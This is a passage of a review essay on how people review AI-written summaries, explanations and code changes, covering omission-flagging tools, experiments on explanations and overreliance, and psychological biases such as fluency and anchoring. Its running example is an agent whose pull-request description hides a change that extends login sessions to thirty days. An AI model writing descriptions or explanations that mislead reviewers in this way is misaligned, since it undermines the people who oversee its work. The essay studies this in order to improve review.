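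The guarantee also covers only what GPT-5 would label an omission. When the researchers instead used two clinicians' labels for 15 conversations, the loss was 6.7% with one clinician's labels and 21.0% with the other's. Statistical methods can't resolve people's disagreements about what a summary should include.

CARE also gives a rough measure of how much more work it takes to check for omissions than for misstatements. For discharge records averaging about 359 sentences, the reviewer had to check 8 sentences of the summary for misstatements and 236 sentences of the source for omissions. The comparison isn't exact because the two targets differ slightly. For omissions, CARE showed the reviewer 26% to 29% of the source for short documents but 62% to 72% for long ones, where a summary would otherwise save the most time. Most of those sentences were false alarms. In a sample of 16 hospital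 records, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the sentences as omissions, while CARE showed 62% of the sentences in records of that type.

Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. In each review, they read the source and the summary, highlighted important content that was missing, and edited the summary. With CARE, the clinicians highlighted or CARE flagged 79.0% of omissions. Without it, the clinicians highlighted 50.4%. Reviews took just over 11 minutes either way.

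The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE flagged but the clinicians did not highlight. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which was not statistically significant. The edited summaries were apparently no more complete with CARE than without it, since editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both cases, according to GPT-5's labels. The three clinicians co-authored the study, so clinicians with no stake in CARE might respond differently.

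### Learning what matters from past summaries

Lin and colleagues determined what was important from what clinicians had chosen to include in their own accounts of hospital stays, rather than by asking a model. Their system, OmitEHR, learned from 5,000 admissions, each with such an account. GPT-5-mini marked which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes appeared in the accounts, directly or indirectly, and a smaller model learned to predict which sentences would be marked.

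For a new admission, the smaller model ranks the sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. A larger model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and OmitEHR shows the reviewer any that are missing. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, because the larger model, which is more expensive, does not have to read the whole record.

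Two clinicians reviewed the ten possible omissions that OmitEHR ranked highest for each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had suggested them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a version that asked GPT-5-mini to judge importance. Both clinicians agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

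These figures may be somewhat high. Each suggestion came with an AI-written note explaining its context, which could have made the suggestion seem more important. The researchers also didn't mix in sentences that were unimportant or already covered by the summary, so it is unclear how often the clinicians would have confirmed a bad suggestion. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of OmitEHR's suggestions, about half the share that at least one of them confirmed.

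OmitEHR may also repeat clinicians' own omissions. If they rarely wrote down a certain kind of problem, the model will learn to rank it low. OmitEHR can flag only the 100 sentences it ranks highest. On average, these included only about half of the sentences reflected in clinicians' accounts, so OmitEHR could not have flagged the rest even if the AI summary had left them all out. The study did not measure what share of all omissions OmitEHR finds, because clinicians would have had to read every record in full, about 580 sentences per admission.

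## Do explanations help people catch AI errors or only make them agree?

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice whether it was right or wrong. In a few, they also helped people reject wrong answers, mainly when the explanation contained something people could check for themselves.

The participants in these experiments solved puzzles, answered exam questions or judged prices; they did not approve code. Typically, a person sees a question and the AI's answer, with or without reasons, and then gives her own final answer. The engineer is in a similar position when an automated reviewer comments "safe to merge, because the change only affects the timer" and she has to decide whether to merge. Unlike the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, these experiments also included wrong advice.

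### Agreement and discrimination

Signal detection theory distinguishes agreeing more often from judging better. Suppose each AI verdict seems more or less sound to an engineer, and she accepts any that seems sounder than a certain threshold. Right verdicts seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound too. An explanation might lower her threshold, so that she accepts more right verdicts and more wrong ones. Or it might make right and wrong verdicts easier to tell apart, so that she accepts more right ones without accepting more wrong ones.

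The theory measures these changes with two proportions: *H*, the share of right advice that she accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*Discrimination* (*d′*) is 0 for a reviewer who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The *criterion* (*c*) falls as she becomes more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. The numbers in this table are invented.

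| What the engineer sees | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Reasons that make her more agreeable | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Reasons that help her judge | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

Overall accuracy can rise even when explanations only make people more likely to agree with the AI. If 90 out of 100 verdicts are right, the engineer makes the right decision 69% of the time when she sees only the verdict. When she also sees reasons that merely make her more agreeable, she is right about 80% of the time, but she accepts six of the ten wrong verdicts instead of four.

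### More acceptance, right or wrong

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected studies with this result and pointed out that the AI was much more accurate than the people in all of them. In one study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87% by itself. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, even if it didn't improve their understanding.

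Bansal's team therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. More than 1,600 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT.

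On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which would also happen if people just became more willing to accept the AI's answer.

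The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes without help, and that noticing them taught people to rely on the AI less. The comparison group saw the AI's confidence, which is itself useful, so explanations that add nothing to a confidence score might still be better than an answer alone.

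### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. Checking a written argument about a difficult passage takes roughly as much effort as answering the question oneself, so the explanation saves little effort and many people don't bother to check. They predict that more people would check if an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task.

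Researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the theory does not precisely predict how hard a task must be for an explanation to reduce overreliance. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when people were paid more for correct answers.

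A highlighted path is an unusually good explanation, though, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A model's written defence of a wrong answer may contain no mistake as obvious as a line through a wall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) makes the related argument that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. The highlighted path was both quick to check and enough to verify the answer, but some explanations have only one of these qualities. "The change only affects the timer" takes two seconds to read but gives the reader no way to verify it. A long mathematical proof might verify an answer completely but take a week to check.

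### A success with law-school questions

The clearest recent evidence that explanations can help comes from an experiment with 80 students in science and technology subjects. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each student ten difficult LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. Twenty students saw only the answers, and another twenty also saw the model's explanations. The other groups saw the answers with either an expert's explanations or the probability the model assigned to each option.

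When the AI was right, students who saw its explanation agreed with it 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only its answer. When the AI was wrong, 47.5% of students with the explanation rejected its answer and found the right one, compared with 27.5% of those without it. The study calls this *recovery*. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation and 48.5% without it.

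The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them, and the results are consistent with that. If *a* is the share of questions the AI got right, then for students with explanations

89.2*a* + 47.5(1 − *a*) = 72.5

which gives *a* = 0.60. The figures for students without explanations give the same answer. Students with the model's explanations therefore beat the AI alone by 12.5 percentage points. The other three groups all did worse than the AI alone, including those with expert explanations, who scored 55.5%.

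The accuracy result is fairly secure, since the model's explanations beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin. The recovery result is less secure. Twenty students faced four wrong answers each, so those with explanations recovered 38 times out of 80 and those without recovered 22 times. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which may be a misprint.

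The published figures give only a minimum for *d′*, because a student may reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. Students with explanations accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so their *d′* was at least 1.17. To match that, students without explanations would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong answers while finding the right one only 27.5% of the time. That is possible but unlikely, so the explanations probably improved discrimination.

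The students could beat the AI only because it was wrong so often. If it had been right more than about 81% of the time, and the students with explanations had kept the same rates of agreement and recovery, they would have done worse than the AI alone because they would have rejected too many correct answers. A reviewer of a mostly reliable agent could also do worse than the agent alone, but might still be worth having if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

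Explanations did not help in the same researchers' experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among 100 people, accuracy was about 25% without AI and 54% to 61% with it, and no form of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People who saw a model's written explanation recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

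In a smaller puzzle experiment, 27 people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, but did not improve further when they saw the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

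### More agreement without more errors caught

Explanations also made people more likely to agree with an AI's advice about used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

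The share of correct decisions rose by about three percentage points, which is more appropriate reliance under the study's definition. Mishra and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. *d′*, a measure of that ability, rose from 0.27 to 0.35 when calculated from the published rates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with explanations were correct in about 65% of decisions, ten percentage points below the AI alone.

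In the same experiment, some participants saw two separate AI verdicts in addition to the overall one, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. They accepted more right advice than participants who saw only the overall verdict (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but rejected less wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). The two groups were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong (*d′* was 0.30 and 0.31, respectively), so the difference was almost entirely a lower threshold for accepting advice.

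The extra verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. The researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, but people still treated agreement as confirmation. In ordinary use, agreement would probably be some evidence that the advice is right, but people could easily give it too much weight.

Because the AI was right three times out of four, the extra agreement raised accuracy by about two points. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

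*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more persuasive explanations did not make people agree more with an AI's predictions. Given a few facts about a person, 320 participants predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

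Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions. Only neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than they did with the prediction alone. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people did not find the most extreme explanations convincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, so people with explanations seemed worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People also took longer to decide after reading the most persuasive explanations, without a significant gain in accuracy.

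In another experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to keep participants from verifying the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation of a problem from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but usually not enough to solve it. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and half of the answers were wrong.

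Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates while working towards an answer, or a summary of that trace. Another group saw a *one-sided explanation*, written afterwards by a different model to defend the answer. (A fifth group saw arguments for and against it.)

The study concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but its figures only partly support this. *False trust*, which the study defines as the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%), compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations and 41.9% with traces.

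The reasoning traces look even better in signal detection terms. They raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and barely changed acceptance of wrong answers (54.2% and 54.0%), so *d′* rose from 0.16 to 0.57. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if these judgements were independent, the rise of about 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be due to chance. Summaries of the traces gave a *d′* of 0.39.

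The table sets three of the experiments side by side. Each arrow runs from people without explanations to people with them.

| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | From the model that answered | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% (counting only those who then found the right answer) | At least 1.17 with explanations |
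| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | From the model that answered | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | One-sided, from another model | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% | 0.16 → 0.44 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Reasoning trace | 60.4% → 75.0% | 45.8% → 46.0% | 0.16 → 0.57 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right advice in every row. Only the LSAT experiment shows a substantial rise in the rejection of wrong advice.

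### Why the results differ

The most important difference may be whether a wrong answer comes with a visibly worse explanation, as it always did in the mazes. Palod and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. An explanation that contradicts itself warns the reader that the answer may be wrong, much as the path through the wall does.

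The LSAT results may have a similar cause. The expert explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. Students who saw these recovered from 36.2% of wrong answers, compared with 47.5% for those who saw ChatGPT-5's own explanations. A model's explanation of its own mistake may contain a gap in logic that a careful human writer would have hidden. But the expert explanations were at most two sentences long, which could also explain the difference.

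People's reactions to the reasoning traces fit this account too. When participants rated a trace as unhelpful, they judged 35.6% of the answers to be correct, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. When they rated it as helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. Poor reasoning seems to have made them more skeptical, while plausible reasoning led them to accept most answers. If so, explanations could become less useful as models improve, because the remaining mistakes may come with more convincing reasoning.

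Explanations also seem to work better when the material given to the person contains everything needed to determine the answer, as with an LSAT question or a maze. A few facts about a student's family and study habits can't show whether he passed, however carefully someone checks the AI's reasoning, and pricing a car takes expert judgement. Code review is mostly closer to the LSAT, since the diff shows exactly what the agent changed, though not whether anyone asked for the change.

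An explanation also has to be easy to compare with the material it explains. The LSAT explanations were text about text, whereas readers of the puzzle explanations had to translate words back into shapes. A written list of directions through a maze ("left, up, right") has the same drawback. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason the two tasks gave opposite results, but they used a different model for each task, so they can't rule out that ChatGPT-5 wrote better explanations. An English paragraph about a diff also has to be translated back into code, at least by an engineer who doesn't know the code well.

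Whether an explanation helps also seems to depend on what the reader already knows. In the exam experiment, people who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 63.6% with the reasoning trace. People who said they could not solve it judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with the trace. The groups were small and people classified themselves, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because experts have their own ways of checking an answer, and a long explanation may distract them from using those.

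Differences in payment probably don't explain the pattern. The LSAT students earned money for each correct answer, while the people judging cars received a fixed fee, and higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze tasks. But Bansal and colleagues also paid for accuracy and found no benefit from explanations, and participants in the visual puzzle experiments were paid on the same terms as the LSAT students.

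People's opinions of an explanation do not reliably indicate its effects. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. The LSAT students gave their highest ratings for trust and clarity to the explanations that helped them most. In the exam experiment, however, participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, although they judged answers at least as accurately with the traces.

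By these standards, "safe to merge, because the change only affects the timer" is a poor explanation. The word "only" makes it a claim about the entire diff, so the engineer would have to read all 2,000 lines to check it. If the comment instead said "session length is unchanged" and named the line that sets it, she could look at that line, see thirty days instead of one hour, and reject the change.

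## Why do readers accept a fluent summary without checking it?

Psychologists have strong evidence for three tendencies that could lead a reviewer to accept a well-written summary without checking it. People tend to find text more believable when it is easy to read, to interpret later information in light of the first account they see, and to stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. The evidence from people reading AI-written text is more limited, and much of it has more than one possible explanation.

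### Text that is easy to read

*Processing fluency* is how easy it feels to take something in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

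The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about 0.49 in an analysis of 70 studies. Alter and Oppenheimer's 2009 review describes similar results for many other kinds of ease, including clear fonts and simple words.

Good prose used to be a reasonable clue to competence because, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, it took education and editing to produce. With a language model, it now takes almost no effort, whether the content is right or wrong. If fluency affects review, we would expect people to accept more misstatements from a smoothly written summary than from a clumsy one that makes the same claims.

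Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were invented but equally polished, including one about a fictional "Hua Dynasty". When people saw only the text, they rated the invented summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not significant. One participant said the summaries "sound believable and well written", and another judged them by how the text "was worded and flowed".

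This fits the fluency account but doesn't establish it, because every summary was fluent. The researchers also excluded people who knew the subjects well, so participants may have missed the inventions because they had no way to recognize them. In the text-only condition, the inventions were about silk and matcha while the true summary was about quantum computing, so the topics may have affected the ratings.

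An earlier study, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), gives some reason to doubt that fluency has a large effect. Readers found AI-written passages clearer and more engaging than human-written ones, but no more competent or trustworthy. However, they rated whole passages, which might not reveal a small bias towards believing individual claims.

Repetition may be a bigger problem for code review than clear wording. Someone reviewing a change might read that new tests cover expired sessions in the description, in a code comment and in an automated reviewer's verdict. The claim could seem truer each time, even if all three texts repeat one mistake. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* found some evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking are more susceptible to repetition unless somebody warns them.

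### What the reviewer reads first

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or judgement on later ones. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

An engineer who first reads the description, "a faulty timer caused the early logouts", may read all 38 files as parts of a timer fix. The line that lengthens sessions to thirty days could then look like one more timer setting. If she started with the diff, she would have to work out what that line was for. Because of anchoring, her judgment of the change should therefore depend on whether she reads the description or the diff first.

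The order in which people see information affects their numerical estimates. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared people who saw an anchor before some background information with people who saw it afterwards. The average distance between estimate and anchor was 0.51 of the distance between anchor and truth when the anchor came first, and 0.68 when it came later, so people stayed closer to an early anchor. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

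The most direct evidence on AI summaries comes from a shopping study. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, with the order varied. At each stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers had rewritten each real summary into a positive and a negative version.

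Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries influenced people's judgement more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted they would side more with the summaries.

If the same is true of code, reading the description first does limited harm to an engineer who then reads the diff, because the diff can still change her mind. The harm would be greater if she stopped after the description. But 2,000 lines of code are much harder to absorb than a few customer reviews, so a diff might be less able to overturn a first impression. The experiment also shows only that summaries shift opinions, not that they cause mistakes, because people can reasonably disagree about a dog leash.

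Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their judgements more. A team that asks its reviewers whether AI summaries sway them may therefore get a misleading answer.

Anchoring is also hard to separate from two simpler effects. One is *primacy*, the tendency to remember best what came first, which *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) distinguishes from anchoring. The other is using the AI's output as intended. The developers studied by Tufano and colleagues commented mostly on the places an AI review had pointed to, which may have been anchoring or just the intended use of the review.

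### An answer that seems good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing* in 1956 with a mathematical argument rather than an experiment. He described an animal that looks for food but can't see far. It can survive by taking the first meal that meets its needs, without comparing every possible meal. A reviewer satisfices if she approves a change because the description makes sense and the tests pass.

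Accepting a summary without checking it is often reasonable. Suppose one summary in 50 hides an error that matters, and a proper check takes 30 minutes and finds 70% of such errors. An engineer who checked every summary would spend about 36 hours for each error she found. That would be a poor use of her time on a hobby project, but a bank might consider it worthwhile.

However, the engineer has to do the checking, while customers may suffer most of the harm from an error. She would also struggle to learn how often errors occur. Even if she checked 20 descriptions perfectly, there would be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them hid an error. She might then conclude that descriptions are reliable and stop checking.

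The best evidence from code review is an experiment with 385 developers, which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues report in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Each developer reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label affected their decisions or altered the effect of complexity.

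Satisficing predicts this result, because complex code takes more effort to check, and harder checking also seemed to increase overreliance in the maze experiments. Fluency alone does not predict it, since code that is hard to read should seem less sound. But some developers may have tried just as hard with the complex code and still missed the error. They were also judging code rather than a summary, so it is an inference that reviewers rely on summaries most when the source is hardest to read. This seems likely, since a summary saves the most effort in those cases.

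Reviewers describe themselves as more cautious than readers who accept a fluent summary without checking it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they said they were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated tests. This held for all eight types of change in the survey. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change and 21 were more willing. The study treats these differences as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second.

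Reviewers may mean what they say but fail to act on it when the code gets complicated. Other evidence on labels is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 28 students, who did more of some kinds of checking and performed better when they knew an AI had written the code. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, invented summaries scored 5.04 with a "Made with AI" banner and 6.28 without one, though the topics differed again. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers trusted AI-written research abstracts more when they knew how much of the writing an AI had done. Readers can learn from a label who wrote the text, but that doesn't help them much in deciding whether a particular claim is true.

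People may also lower their standards after a helpful conversation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that somebody could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person then received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief.

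People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more wrong answers unchanged. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. For instance, if the assistant had asked who should install the lock, they were less likely to notice that installation would take more than a week. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher than other people's.

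Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange made people feel understood, so they saw less need to check. The answers also matched their preferences better, so they had fewer reasons to ask for changes, but that doesn't justify accepting a lock that would arrive too late. People's pay did not depend on finding mistakes, so they had little incentive to look hard. Even so, developers who settle the requirements with an agent before it starts work may well be in a similar position.

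The researchers first ran a pilot with 21 people, who also saw an answer that contradicted its own linked source. Only one of them found that error, while six found a broken requirement. To find the factual error, people had to compare the answer with the source, whereas the requirements were in the brief they already had. In the main study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

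### Feeling that one understands

A reader may also stop checking because she believes she has understood. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after being asked to explain in detail how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

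The engineer might similarly feel that she understands the login fix until a colleague asks what happens to a customer who leaves a page open overnight. This is an inference, because people in the original experiments rated what they already knew about devices, not what they had just learned from a text. Still, it suggests that asking a reviewer to explain the change without looking at the description would be an easy test of her understanding.

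*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that longer AI explanations make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length does not come with greater accuracy. In its experiments, 301 people read questions along with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most of them probably knew little about the subjects of the harder questions. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions in each set, and participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

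Ease of reading can't easily explain why longer explanations are more convincing, because they take more effort to read. People may treat length as a sign of knowledge. If so, an agent could make its description more convincing by adding detail, without offering any more evidence that the code works. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, but the effect depends on how people read, which has probably changed less than the models.

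Steyvers and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high certainty, and analysed the cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The remedy works only if the model's confidence is informative, and it barely was for Ahuja's summaries of fund filings.

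### Making reviewers think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think about a decision before they can accept the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

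Newer experiments also report some benefits. Wang and colleagues cite one in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved decisions about diabetes. Zheng and colleagues cite another in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims.

Ghosh and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to plans, which makes their experiment more relevant to reviewing agents. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The researchers used participants' written feedback to judge whether they had noticed the errors.

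Before giving feedback, some participants had to pick out the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. Others had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered a changed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that either exercise was better than none.

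As published, the study's more elaborate analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. It ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order, with the assumptions exercise last for accuracy and significantly worse than no exercise. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without planted errors. This may be because accurate and inaccurate feedback were accidentally swapped in the analysis. If so, the corrected result would be that looking for assumptions helped significantly.

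Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such exercises could help. Five had initially concentrated on the draft rather than the plan. The exercises made people examine steps they had skipped, and they often went back to the source material, which is what a reviewer with a reassuring summary most needs to do. But the exercises could also give people a false sense of how the model reasons. One participant said the assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks", but GPT-4o had generated the assumption questions from the plan, so they may have had little to do with how the model produced the plan.

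Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to effectiveness. They rated the combination of both exercises significantly more helpful than either alone, but it did not reduce overreliance significantly more. None of the exercises made the tasks feel significantly more demanding overall, so cognitive forcing need not be as unpleasant as participants found it in 2021.

Deciding before seeing the AI's view has a more basic drawback in summary review. The engineer has to read the source first, so she loses the time the summary was supposed to save. In the earlier illustration, reading the full source, recording a verdict and then reading the summary would take her 66 minutes. Her catch rate would rise from 70% to about 79% if the summary still helped her notice 30% of the errors she had missed. That gain could justify the time for a change to a payment system.

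A quicker version would be for the engineer to make a prediction instead of a decision. Before opening the description, she could read the bug report and write down which parts of the program she expects to change. For a faulty logout timer she might list two or three files, so 38 files in the diff would be hard to ignore. This would take a couple of minutes and could alert her to omissions as well as misstatements. None of these experiments tested this shortcut, though, and with five other pull requests waiting she might soon stop doing it.

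## Do citations to the source make a summary quick to check?

Links from a summary's claims to its source can make checking quicker. In one experiment, they saved people about a fifth of their time but didn't help them find errors more often. Links save time only if they point to the right passage and readers open them, and both happen less often than one might hope.

### How a claim gets its source span

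In the login example, a good link would take the engineer from the claim "new tests cover expired sessions" to the lines of the test file that test expired sessions. There are three main ways to produce such a link.

The model can cite as it writes. It receives the source in numbered passages, along with an instruction to end each sentence with the number of a passage that supports it. It chooses each citation before it has a complete text to review.

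Software can also add citations to a finished text. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, link each sentence to the source passage closest to it in meaning, using a similarity score like the one in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. The simplest version always picks exactly one passage, even if the sentence needs two or the source doesn't support it. Batista and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict whether a sentence needs no citation, one or several. It was right 71% of the time on one public dataset, and 96% after they corrected the dataset's errors by hand, such as three citations for "Scotland's national dish is haggis". Even with the right number of citations, the closest passage might not support the sentence. For the claim about expired sessions, for example, it might be a test of password resets.

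The last method is to choose the passages first and write the summary only from those. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which one program extracted key sentences from documents and GPT-3.5 rewrote them as a paragraph. Analysts then judged whether software could find support for each sentence. They found full support for at least 74% of sentences about news and cyber security, and for 59% of sentences about disasters, where the sources included social media posts. These rates were higher on all three topics than when GPT-3.5 summarised the documents directly. However, the news extracts had only about five sentences and the software showed the analysts three of them, so it was very likely to show any sentence that gave support.

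*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter method for tables of data. To report "30 points", the model writes a placeholder that names a cell in the table, and a program fills in the number. In basketball reports that the researchers checked by hand, more than 99% of the placeholders named the right cell. Software that searched the table for matching numbers after the text was written found the right cell less than half the time, because many cells contain the same number. With either method, the words around a number can still be wrong.

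### Citation precision and recall

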